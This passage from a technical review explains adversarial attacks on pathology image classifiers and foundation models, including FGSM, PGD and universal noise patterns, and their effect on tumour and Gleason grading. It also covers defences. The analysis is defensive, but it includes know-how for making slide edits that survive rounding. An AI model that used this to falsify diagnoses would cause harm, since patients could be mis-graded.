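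### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a patch has only four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier predicts pattern 4 if the score is above 0 and pattern 3 if it is below. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1, the noise limit ε.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
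|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | |
| Original patch | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Altered patch | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others, so all four changes raise the score. The gain is the limit times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs:

change in score = ε × Σ|w_i| = 0.1 × (0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.4

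The patch started at −0.3, so any limit above 0.3/4, or 0.075, would have been enough to change the prediction.

A patch of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that the possible change in the score grows in proportion to this number. With n values and weights of average size m, the score can move by ε·m·n even though no single value moves by more than ε. If the weights average 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the score can move by about 1.5, which is three times the margin by which the patch in the earlier rotation example favoured pattern 3.

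Random noise has much less effect because the positive and negative changes it makes to the score mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, random changes of ±0.001 typically move this score by about 0.004. The attacker's noise moves it 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528). A classifier that tolerates random noise from a camera sensor may therefore still fail under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial noise on a weighted-sum classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but people could still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

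### One step or many

A deep network's output changes almost linearly when the image changes very slightly, even though the network does not compute a single weighted sum. For these small changes, the gradient of the loss acts as the weights. It measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Training reduces the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

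Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full limit, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the patch, y its correct class, θ the network's weights and L the loss. To push the network's prediction towards a chosen class, such as pattern 4, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the noise.

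FGSM finds the most damaging noise within the limit for a weighted-sum classifier, but it may not for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Many networks apply different linear rules in different regions of the space of possible images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a straight line in the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a line in a random direction. This is evidence against the simple explanation that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and a reason for the attacker to recompute the gradient.

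Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so after every small step, of size α:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)))

The symbol Π stands for a correction that brings any value beyond the limit back to it. With steps of 0.04 and a limit of 0.1, the score of the four-pixel patch goes from −0.3 to −0.14 and then to 0.02, which already changes the prediction. A third step would change each pixel by 0.12 in total, so the correction reduces the change to 0.1 and the score ends at 0.1, the same as with FGSM. The two methods agree here because this classifier's weights never change. On deep networks, PGD often finds stronger noise than FGSM.

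In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit for each of several images. The loss ended at nearly the same value each time, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They used handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, so someone testing a tissue classifier should still check whether more steps or new starting points raise the flip rate.

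### The units of the noise limit

A noise limit can't be interpreted without its scale. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one grey level is 1. Many programs divide the values by 255, which makes one level 0.0039. Preprocessing for networks pretrained on everyday photographs usually then subtracts an average and divides by roughly 0.225, which makes one level about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a photograph classifier with a limit of 0.007, which was one grey level after that network's own conversion.

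### Breast tumour patches

Before releasing the REET toolbox, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, attacked ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that detected tumour in patches of breast tissue. They used 1,157 patches with at least five tumour cells and 878 with none. Leaving out patches with one to four made the task easier than routine work. In cross-validation, the network reached 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.96. They don't report keeping each patient's patches in the same fold, so these figures may be too high for new patients.

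Foote and colleagues computed separate noise for each patch with a version of PGD that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. They separately limited the share of pixels changed, the average change, the root mean square change and the largest change. Every attack succeeded even under strict limits, such as changing only 20% of the pixels or changing no pixel by more than 0.5, which they describe as the smallest change that can alter a pixel value. That description fits a scale of 0 to 255, where half a level can round up to a whole one. The same limit is 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

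They also looked for a single noise pattern that would work on every patch. Instead of maximising the loss for one patch, they maximised the sum over the training patches that contained tumour:

δ* = argmax_δ Σ_i L(f(x_i + δ), y_i)

where f is the network and δ the shared pattern. Added to test patches that the network had correctly called tumour, the pattern made it miss 319 of 376, or 84.8%. It had worked on 88.2% of the training patches, so it lost little on new ones. Foote and colleagues computed it only for hiding tumours, and did not test a pattern that creates false alarms.

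An attacker computes a universal pattern once and needs no access to the model when a patient's slide arrives. But the pattern is the size of a patch, so it will be misaligned if the grading software cuts the slide along a different grid. The experiment did not test the effect of this misalignment.

One test compared the network with a pathologist on 20 tumour patches that the network had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The pathologist labelled two copies of the set of original and attacked patches without knowing the correct labels. In the first copy, the pathologist found tumour in 17 originals and 18 attacked patches. In the second, the pathologist found tumour in 18 of each.

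The attacks therefore did not measurably change this pathologist's diagnosis. The abstract describes the noise as imperceptible to trained pathologists, but this pathologist had to look for tumour cells, not noise. All 20 patches contained tumour, so answering "tumour" every time would have scored 20 out of 20. The test can't show whether the noise would make a pathologist see cancer in benign tissue.

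Foote and colleagues also mapped the network's internal features in two dimensions. Attacked tumour patches were closer to real non-tumour patches than to other tumour patches, so the noise had moved them into the other class rather than just degrading them. The attacks also changed which pixels most influenced the classification. When an attack hid a tumour, the influence shifted away from the tumour cells, and when an attack created a false alarm, the influence shifted to non-cancerous cells. If a grading system shows the pathologist a map of suspicious areas, an attack could therefore distort both the map and the grade.

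### Kidney and stomach cancer

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared a larger convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer on two tasks. The first task was to sort kidney cancers into three types. The networks were trained on 897 patients from a public archive and tested on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. The second task was to separate two types of stomach cancer, with 191 training patients and 249 test patients from Bern.

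The researchers cut each slide into patches 256 micrometres wide, discarded blurry ones, normalised the stain with the Macenko method and randomly kept 100 patches. During training, each patch had the same label as its slide. During testing, they averaged the patch scores for each slide. They used PGD attacks with perturbation limits of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015, and repeated each experiment five times.

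They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express this as a contest:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part represents the attack, which searches within the limit for the noise δ that gives the highest loss. The outer part represents training, which adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average, E, of that highest loss over the data. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained with PGD at a limit of 0.0015, the strongest of their three test levels. The table gives the patient-level AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

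| Task and network | Trained on | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | Ordinary patches | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, transformer | Ordinary patches | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, ResNet | Attacked patches | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer | Attacked patches | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
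| Stomach, ResNet | Ordinary patches | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet | Attacked patches | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer | Attacked patches | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

On the stomach task, the ordinary ResNet had an AUROC of 0.000 under the strongest noise. It ranked every pair of patients with different cancer types in the wrong order, which a loss of information alone would not cause. Averaging over 100 patches didn't help because the attack pushed the errors in the same direction.

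The stomach task was also harder before the attack (0.782 compared with 0.960), so more patches probably lay close to the decision boundary. Patches of Gleason patterns 3 and 4 are likely to lie close to it too, so the stomach results may be the better guide to prostate grading. However, the small training set could also have made the stomach network fragile.

### How much safer the transformer was

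With ordinary training, the transformer withstood the noise much better than ResNet. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues therefore recommend transformers for pathology software, but their results with adversarial training complicate this advice. On kidney cancer, the ResNet trained on attacked patches beat both the similarly trained transformer and the ordinary one at all three noise levels. On stomach cancer, the adversarially trained transformer was ahead at the two higher levels. The choice of network matters most for teams that do not train on attacked images.

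The researchers also measured the attack success rate on 450 kidney patches. They define success as a change in the prediction score, but the rates only make sense as flip rates, meaning the share of patches whose predicted class changed. They included BiT, a larger convolutional network with more pretraining, to check whether size or pretraining explained the transformer's advantage. The table gives the rates at a noise limit of 0.0015, except for AdvDrop, which removes fine detail instead of adding noise and has its own strength scale.

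| Attack | ResNet | BiT | Transformer | ResNet, trained on attacks | Transformer, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.0% | 46.0% | 12.9% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| PGD | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| FAB (searches for the smallest noise that works) | 44.4% | 56.4% | 12.0% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Square (black-box) | 24.0% | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | 48.7% | 56.9% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
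| AdvDrop, highest setting | 55.8% | 70.0% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 64.4% |

The transformer's advantage in flip rate over either convolutional network was less than tenfold at every noise level, and 3.5-fold against PGD at 0.0015, although the abstract describes transformers as "orders of magnitude" more robust. PGD flipped 14.4% of ResNet's patches at 0.00025 and 14.4% of the transformer's at 0.0015, so the transformer tolerated six times as much noise for the same damage. At a limit of 0.1, the advantage almost disappeared, with flip rates of 64.0% and 60.9%.

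Even at the large limit of 0.1, Square and AutoAttack both flipped only 54.9% of patches for ResNet, 58.0% for BiT and 55.8% for the transformer. The most likely reason is that only patches the network had classified correctly beforehand could count as flipped, and that all of those flipped. An accuracy of just over half would be plausible, since each patch inherits its slide's label even if it contains little typical tumour. If this is right, AutoAttack at 0.0015 flipped 89% of the patches that ResNet had classified correctly and 24% of those the transformer had.

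Size and pretraining do not seem to explain the difference between the networks, because BiT has more of both than ResNet and was no more robust overall. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer's gradients were consistently smaller. The score shift from faint noise is roughly the noise limit times the sum of the gradient sizes, so smaller gradients mean less damage. They also found that the transformer kept the cancer types further apart in its internal features. Wider class separation also meant fewer flips in the earlier rotation experiments.

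Small gradients can also cause an attack that follows them to miss damaging noise. The Square attack is a useful check because it uses no gradients. It tries changes in random square areas and keeps those that work. It too ranked the transformer first, but at 0.0015 it flipped only half as many of ResNet's patches as PGD did and took 32 seconds per patch instead of 2.5. FGSM flipped nearly as many patches as PGD in less than a tenth of a second each, as expected if a network is almost linear over so small a change.

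Many recent graders use transformer-based pathology foundation models. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes attacks on these models.

### What adversarial training did not cover

Adversarial training raised ResNet's kidney AUROC under the strongest noise from 0.429 to 0.932 and lowered it by 0.006 on clean images. The test was favourable because the training attack and the strongest test attack used the same method and limit. At a limit of 0.1, PGD flipped 72.4% of patches for the adversarially trained ResNet and 64.0% for the ordinary one. In the last row of the table, AdvDrop succeeded more often against both adversarially trained networks than against their ordinary versions. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues accept that this defence needs precise knowledge of the attack.

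Training on random noise is no substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 89% of attacked digits after ordinary training and 18% after adversarial training. After training on random noise, it misclassified 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise.

Accuracy on clean images fell more on the stomach task, from 0.782 to 0.754 for ResNet and from 0.768 to 0.737 for the transformer. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) saw a similar pattern in radiology in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. Adversarial training clearly reduced accuracy on their small knee and lung datasets, but much less on 191,027 chest X-rays. Dual batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values separately for clean and attacked images, removed the remaining gap. In the kidney experiment,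 it gave no more protection than ordinary adversarial training. A Gleason team with a few thousand labelled patches would probably lose some accuracy with adversarial training.

### From kidney patches to a Gleason grade

The table combines the flip rates with the biopsy rules to show how the flips would affect a man's grade, assuming that PGD flips Gleason patches as often as it flipped kidney patches and that every flip goes from pattern 3 to pattern 4. Each list gives the number of flipped patches at limits of 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015, for networks with ordinary training.

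| Core | Flips needed to raise the grade | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pattern 3, 40 pattern 4 | 11 | 9, 21, 30 | 1, 4, 9 |
| 100 pattern 3 | 1, or 5 if the software ignores smaller areas | 14, 35, 50 | 2, 7, 14 |

Under these assumptions, the transformer would keep the mixed core in grade group 2 at all three noise levels. The core of pure pattern 3 would still move to grade group 2, at the weakest level if there is no minimum area and at the middle level if the minimum is five patches.

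Both assumptions could be wrong. The flip rates count changes to any class, but an attacker who wants a higher grade needs changes in one direction. However, borderline pattern 3 patches may flip more easily than patches of distinct kidney cancer types.

The kidney system also averaged 100 patches per slide, which makes it unusually robust. *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification* (2022) notes that an attack on such a system must alter a large share of a slide's patches. It reports that systems that learn which patches matter and rely heavily on them are far more vulnerable. An attention-based Gleason grader is such a system, and under the biopsy rule a single patch of a higher pattern can have a similarly large effect on the grade.

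### Whether anyone could see the noise

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked three kidney patches, each at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5, and asked one doctor whether the noise was visible. They fitted a curve to the answers and estimated that noise becomes visible at a strength of 0.19 for attacks on ResNet and 0.13 for attacks on the transformer. A pathologist with long experience of digital slides might notice fainter noise. Three patches also cannot represent all tissue, and noise is probably easier to see in the smooth, pale opening of a gland than among crowded nuclei.

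If the strengths were evenly spaced, the faintest noise the doctor saw was about 0.01, nearly seven times the strongest level in the AUROC experiments (0.0015). The study therefore extrapolates the visibility of those levels from much stronger noise. The extrapolation is still safe, because the lower visibility threshold is 87 times 0.0015. The weak evidence matters more for the tests at 0.1, because the attack would be visible if the threshold were only slightly lower.

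In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), the first authors judged the visibility of attacks by comparing original and attacked images side by side, with perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.06, and also computed an index of structural similarity. This is a stricter test than a clinic would apply, because a pathologist reading an altered slide has no original to compare it with. A fairer test for prostate grading would mix original and attacked cores and ask several pathologists which ones look altered.

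### What survives saving the image

The kidney and stomach article does not give the scale of its pixel values. If they ran from 0 to 1, the three noise levels equal 0.06, 0.19 and 0.38 of one grey level. The noise would be even smaller if the software also divided the pixel values by 0.225, and close to zero if they ran from 0 to 255. On any usual scale, the strongest noise was less than half a grey level.

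An 8-bit file can't store changes smaller than half a level. If an attack raises a pixel from 180 to 180.38, saving the image rounds it back to 180. The same happens to every other pixel, so the saved patch is identical to the original and the classifier gives its original answer. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that 8-bit images discard any information finer than one level. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) counts an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding, because the noise its attacks add is so faint that the effect of rounding "cannot be ignored".

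The way software rounds pixel values can change the result, because some programs drop the decimals. If an attacker raises a pixel from 180 to 180.38, it becomes 180 again, but if the attacker lowers it to 179.62, it becomes 179, a full level darker. About half the noise would vanish and the other half would grow to more than twice its size. A tester who saves attacked patches should use the same software as the real system, or the experiment may measure the wrong noise.

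An attacker using noise smaller than half an intensity level must therefore add it after the grading program has opened the file, normalised the stain and prepared the patch, while the pixel values are still stored in memory as decimals. In most laboratories this requires control of the analysis server, and an attacker with that control has easier ways to change a grade.

But rounding does not protect the laboratory against a clinic that edits its own slide files, because the clinic can plan for it. A change of 0.38 of a level to every value disappears when the file is saved, but a change of one full level to 38% of the values remains. In a weighted-sum classifier, choosing the values with the largest weights moves the score at least as far as the fainter noise would have. The breast experiment, in which altering 20% of the pixels was enough, suggests that deep networks are vulnerable to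 the same approach. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *DMS*) found that saving attacked images as whole numbers weakened the attacks considerably, but that choosing the direction of rounding from the gradient restored part of their strength.

One full level is 0.0039 on the scale of 0 to 1, which is 1/33 of the lower of the two visibility thresholds. The clinic could therefore use much stronger noise without it becoming visible, but storage and processing could weaken the noise. Scanners usually store slides with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and the grading software may then cut the slide along an unexpected grid, resize the patches and normalise their colours. The clinic can account for these steps when computing the noise only if it knows them or can guess them well. Neither the breast study nor the kidney and stomach study reports results for noise that went through a saved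 slide file.

To test for this attacker, a laboratory should add adversarial noise of one, two and four grey levels to the slide file of a prostate core, save it in the scanner's own format and run the whole grader on the result. It should do this once with noise designed to raise the grade and once with noise designed to lower it. It should also repeat the run with random noise of the same size, to tell how many of the changed grades come from the attack and how many from saving the file again.

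## Attacks on foundation models and Gleason graders, and the defences

In 2022 Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues advised developers of pathology software to use vision transformers, because faint adversarial noise reduced a transformer's performance much less than a convolutional network's. Most pathology foundation models are transformers, so many recent Gleason graders already use them. Researchers have since attacked foundation models with stronger noise, and most failed badly.

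### One noise pattern for many models

In June 2026 Wang, Yang and colleagues published a noise pattern that disrupts many pathology models at once, in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. Foote and colleagues had earlier found a universal pattern for one breast tumour network by maximising its error on labelled patches. The newer attack ignores the labels and targets the embedding, on which every later stage of a grader depends. It adjusts the pattern δ, within the noise limit, to make the embedding h of each altered patch as unlike the original's as possible:

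δ* = argmin_δ Σ_i cos(h(x_i), h(x_i + δ))

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

The team developed the pattern on one foundation model, UNI2-h, using 900 patches of colorectal tissue, which took about 13 minutes on one workstation. For each model, they then trained a single-layer classifier on unaltered patches and tested it on other patches with and without the pattern. KimiaNet and CSCO are convolutional networks, and the other three models are transformers.

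| Model | Test patches | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Colorectal, nine tissue types | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Colorectal, nine tissue types | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Colorectal, nine tissue types | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| KimiaNet | Lung and colon | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| CSCO | Lung and colon | 83.1% | 20.0% |
| KimiaNet | Six tumour types | 87.2% | 57.5% |
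| CSCO | Six tumour types | 51.0% | 11.6% |

Random guessing among nine equally common tissue types would be right 11% of the time, so UNI2-h lost almost all its ability to tell them apart. The attackers did not use the internals of the other models. Random noise of the same size barely changed the accuracy of any foundation model, so the loss of accuracy came from the structure of the attack pattern.

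Wang and colleagues noticed that the pattern contains dark specks that look like scattered cell nuclei. All pathology models learn to rely on nuclei, which may be why false ones confuse so many of them. The pattern also has a faint grid that matches the tiles into which a transformer divides a patch. Smooth muscle patches resisted the attack better than other tissue, probably because their texture is uniform. This would help a Gleason grader very little, because the patterns it has to recognise are in the glands.

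The attack causes errors without pushing predictions towards a chosen class, so an attacker can't rely on it to turn pattern 3 into pattern 4 on an unfamiliar model. But under the biopsy rule, undirected errors raise the grade. Suppose a core has 100 patches of pattern 3 and the noise makes half of them wrong, spread evenly among benign tissue, pattern 4 and pattern 5. About 17 patches would then count as pattern 5, and the core would go from 3+3=6 to 3+5=8, which is grade group 4. A pathologist would probably question such a jump, especially if it happened in several cores.

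An attacker with a copy of the patient's slide and the model's weights can do more damage. When Wang and colleagues computed separate noise for each patch, UNI2-h's accuracy on those patches fell to 0%, but the same noise left accuracy on other patches at 95.0%. Noise computed for one tissue type reduced accuracy on new patches of that type to 29.8%.

None of these patches came from the prostate. The experiments also aligned the pattern exactly with each patch, and the article does not measure how much misalignment or compression would weaken the pattern in a saved slide file.

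### Whether to prefer transformers

These results seem to contradict the 2022 advice, perhaps because the noise was much stronger. Wang and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 20 grey levels out of 255, about fifty times the strongest noise in the main 2022 experiments, if those used a scale of 0 to 1.

The 2022 study tested one much larger noise limit, about 25 grey levels on that scale, at which the transformer's advantage almost disappeared. The two studies therefore agree where their noise limits are similar. The transformer's large advantage was against noise so faint that saving the image would remove it.

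The strength of the attack method matters as well as the noise limit. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) used the one-step FGSM attack to test models that learn from images and text together. The attack had little effect at a limit of 0.01, but cut accuracy by up to 14% at 0.1 and up to 20% at 0.3. These losses are smaller than those from the universal pattern, but FGSM is also a weaker attack. When Wang and colleagues used it, UNI2-h still scored 67.2%, compared with 12.3% under their own attack. Good results under FGSM alone may therefore reflect a weak attack instead of a strong model. The 2025 benchmark also found larger losses on tasks with more classes, so graders that must separate benign tissue and three Gleason patterns may be more vulnerable.

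*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compared four small networks on medical images of subjects such as blood cells and skin. Every network lost much of its accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. The ranking of designs can depend on the attack, as a compact transformer had the best average rank under FGSM but a simpler attention-based network ranked above it under PGD.

Yajnik and colleagues provide the best recent support for the 2022 advice, since the foundation models they tested withstood disturbances better than convolutional networks. But the foundation models had learned from large collections of tissue, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of their design from that of their training. Some of the smaller transformers, including Hibou and the first version of Phikon, did poorly, as did the convolutional networks.

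A team may have good reasons to choose a transformer-based foundation model, such as its accuracy and its tolerance of ordinary image faults, but the model does not protect a grader against an attacker who can edit slide files. A laboratory should still require an attack test.

### From patches to whole slides

A slide-level system might average out the effect of an attack on its patches. Wang and colleagues tested this on SlideChat, an assistant that answers written questions about a whole slide. They computed a new pattern for CONCH, the model that SlideChat uses to read patches, and added it to the slide's patches. Overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. The loss was larger on some questions, such as whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, where accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

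The researchers conclude that combining patches does not smooth out the attack. But the overall drop of 5.1 points is modest, given that the attackers knew the patch model and altered patches across the slide. SlideChat was also right only about half the time before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose. The result shows that noise can change a slide's diagnosis, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a Gleason grader would lose.

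Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, found much larger losses after altering one patch per slide. They attacked three foundation models that each produce one embedding per slide. Grisi and colleagues tested two of these models, PRISM and TITAN, on prostate biopsies. The attacker knew the foundation model but not the classifier on top, which is a realistic assumption for graders built on public weights. In each of 300 slides per task, the attack changed the colour values of one randomly chosen patch, out of about a thousand, by up to 4 grey levels. The table gives the slide-level accuracy before and after the one-step attack.

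| Model | Tumour in lymph nodes | Three kidney cancer types | Twelve brain tumour types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 84.3% → 51.3% | 96.4% → 93.6% | 90.6% → 86.0% |
| PRISM | 95.3% → 45.4% | 90.0% → 44.4% | 89.9% → 28.3% |
| TITAN | 98.3% → 41.8% | 94.5% → 79.1% | 95.9% → 66.6% |

The abstract reports losses of "up to 20%", but PRISM lost 62 points on the brain tumours. CHIEF lost less than five points on five of the six tasks and 33 on the sixth, so a model's robustness on one task is weak evidence of its robustness on another. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to attack, but three models are too few to test this, and Yajnik's results don't show such a trend.

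One patch in a thousand can't move a plain average this far, so the attacked patch must have gained a large influence on the slide's embedding, as a patch with a high attention weight does. The attack also worked more often on normal lymph node slides than on slides with tumour, perhaps because the system has learned that one tumour patch is enough for a positive result. A biopsy grader may learn a similar rule for higher Gleason patterns, which would make false upgrades easier to cause than false downgrades.

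Prostate cores may be more vulnerable to this attack than these slides. The cores that Arrivat and colleagues prepared had as few as 68 patches, so one altered patch would be a larger share of the tissue. Liu and colleagues picked the patch at random, and they expect that the attack would work better if the attacker chose it more carefully. Altering more patches, up to eight, increased the damage more than strengthening the noise on a single patch did.

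Their table probably understates the worst case for another reason. The multi-step attacks often did less damage than the one-step attack with the same noise limit. A well-tuned multi-step attack should usually do at least as much, so the researchers may not have found the most harmful noise.

### An attack on Gleason grades

Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary-Robust Graph-Based Learning of WSIs*, tested attacks on classifiers that assign prostate biopsies to the five grade groups, using 7,725 cancerous biopsies from PANDA. Their grader treats each patch as a point in a network and links it to its nearest neighbours, so it can use the arrangement of the tissue. A denoising step cleans the patch features before a transformer predicts the grade group.

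The grader was right on 81.3% of unaltered slides. The researchers then added FGSM noise to a randomly chosen 10%, 25% or 50% of the slides. With half of the slides altered, accuracy fell only to 77.9%. The test was weak, so this small drop is limited evidence that the grader is robust.

Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues computed their noise on a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, rather than on CTransPath, the tissue-trained model their grader uses to read patches. Noise usually has less effect on networks other than the one it was computed on. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, measured this on brain tumour images. Noise that lowered one network's patch accuracy by 67 points lowered that of two related networks by 36 and 39 points. The gap between a photograph network and a tissue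 model is probably wider. The universal pattern of 2026 transfers well, but its makers designed it to do so and developed it on a pathology model.

The reported accuracy also mixes altered and unaltered slides. If p is the share of altered slides,

mixed accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on unaltered slides + p × accuracy on altered slides

With p = 0.5 and 81.3% accuracy on the unaltered half of the slides, accuracy on the altered half must have been about 74.4%. The attack therefore lowered accuracy on the altered slides by about 7 points, twice the reported drop. The same calculation gives very different results at the other two levels.

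| Share of slides altered | Reported accuracy | Reported loss | Implied accuracy on altered slides | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.6% | 2.7 points | 54.3% | 27 points |
| 25% | 78.6% | 2.8 points | 70.3% | 11 points |
| 50% | 77.9% | 3.5 points | 74.4% | 7 points |

The same attack should do about the same harm to each altered slide, however many are altered. One explanation for the mismatch is that something else lowered accuracy on every slide. The researchers trained the grader on altered slides before the attack tests, and the 81.3% appears to come from a version without the denoising step. If these changes lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points on all slides, the attack would have lowered it by only about 2 more on the altered ones, which fits all three rows well. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the researchers did not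 report accuracy separately for altered and unaltered slides.

The result is also hard to use because the article gives no noise limit, so readers can't tell whether a pathologist would have seen the noise or whether it would remain after the image was saved. The article reports accuracy under attack but not kappa, so the size of the errors is unknown too.

This experiment gives little support for the denoising step. The grader had the highest accuracy at every attack level, but it was also the most accurate before the attack, and it lost more points than each of the three comparison models. With half of the slides altered, a vision transformer without the denoiser lost 3.1 points. A fair test would compare the same grader with and without the step, under noise computed on the grader itself.

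### Training on attacked images

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes adversarial training as the leading defence against gradient-based attacks. In 2025, Malik and colleagues adapted the method to tissue images as HSAT, which needs no diagnostic labels. It uses the fact that patches from one slide, and slides from one patient, normally share a diagnosis. During training, the attack pushes a patch's embedding away from the embeddings of other patches from the same slide and patient, and the network learns to pull them back together.

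They tested HSAT on OpenSRH, a collection of microscope images of brain tumours and other tissue from 303 patients, divided into seven classes. They trained on images from 243 patients and tested on images from the other 60, with PGD attacks of up to 8 grey levels. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained with HSAT with one trained similarly but without attacks.

| Level | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | HSAT, no attack | HSAT, attacked |
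|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 83.1% | 5.5% | 66.4% | 57.2% |
| Slide | 89.1% | 3.1% | 76.3% | 75.1% |
| Patient | 90.0% | 3.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The protection is real, because the attackers computed their noise on the protected network itself, but it substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Without an attack, the ordinary network classified 54 of the 60 patients correctly and the protected one 46. When the images of every patient were attacked, the ordinary network classified 2 patients correctly and the protected one still classified 46. Given these figures, the protected network would classify more patients correctly only if attackers altered the images of more than about 15% of patients. At patch level, the threshold is about 24%.

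No laboratory expects attacks on that scale. A hospital that replaced its grader with a network like this would make many more ordinary mistakes in order to prevent a few caused by rare attacks. Mistakes between Gleason patterns 3 and 4 would be especially worrying. Adversarial training lowered the AUROC of Ghaffari Laleh's kidney network by less than one point, but the noise used in that training was only about one twentieth as strong.

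A laboratory could instead run a protected network beside its normal grader and send a core to a pathologist when the two disagree strongly. The protected network, which is less accurate, would then serve only as an alarm. None of the studies described here tested this arrangement on prostate biopsies, and whether it is practical would depend on the number of false alarms.

The protection may also not extend to stronger noise, because Malik and colleagues tested only up to 8 grey levels, less than half the limit that Wang and colleagues allowed. Wang and colleagues propose adding their universal pattern to adversarial training, but they did not try it.

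### Cleaning the image before grading

Other defences leave the grader unchanged and try to remove the noise from the image first. The simplest is a smoothing filter, which Wang and colleagues found largely restored the accuracy of all seven foundation models against their standard pattern. But the filter also removes fine detail that the grader may need. The mildest of their three settings erased structures finer than about 2.2 micrometres, and the strongest erased everything finer than about 11 micrometres, which is wider than many cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues consider this loss of image quality unacceptable for diagnosis.

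The opposite approach is to add noise. Liu and colleagues randomly changed every colour value in every patch by up to one grey level to try to disrupt the attack's structure. On lymph node and kidney slides, this reduced the attack's effect and kept the original accuracy. The defence needs almost no computation, but the attackers in this test did not adapt their noise to it.

A more elaborate method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones. The software adds a little random noise to the suspect image, which masks some of the attack, and the diffusion model then rebuilds the image. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) argues for this approach because it doesn't depend on having seen the attack before, and because its random steps make it harder for an attacker to design noise that reliably fools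 the classifier.

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based purification method, outperformed earlier defences on photographs and faces. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced it, describes the method as slow and sensitive to colour. Both limits matter in pathology, where a man's biopsies can yield thousands of patches and stain colours differ between laboratories. In *Divide and Conquer* (2025), Pei, Lyu and colleagues add that applying the same amount of noise everywhere also damages normal pixels and can cause wrong predictions, while applying very little does not stop the attack. They propose treating different parts of the image differently.

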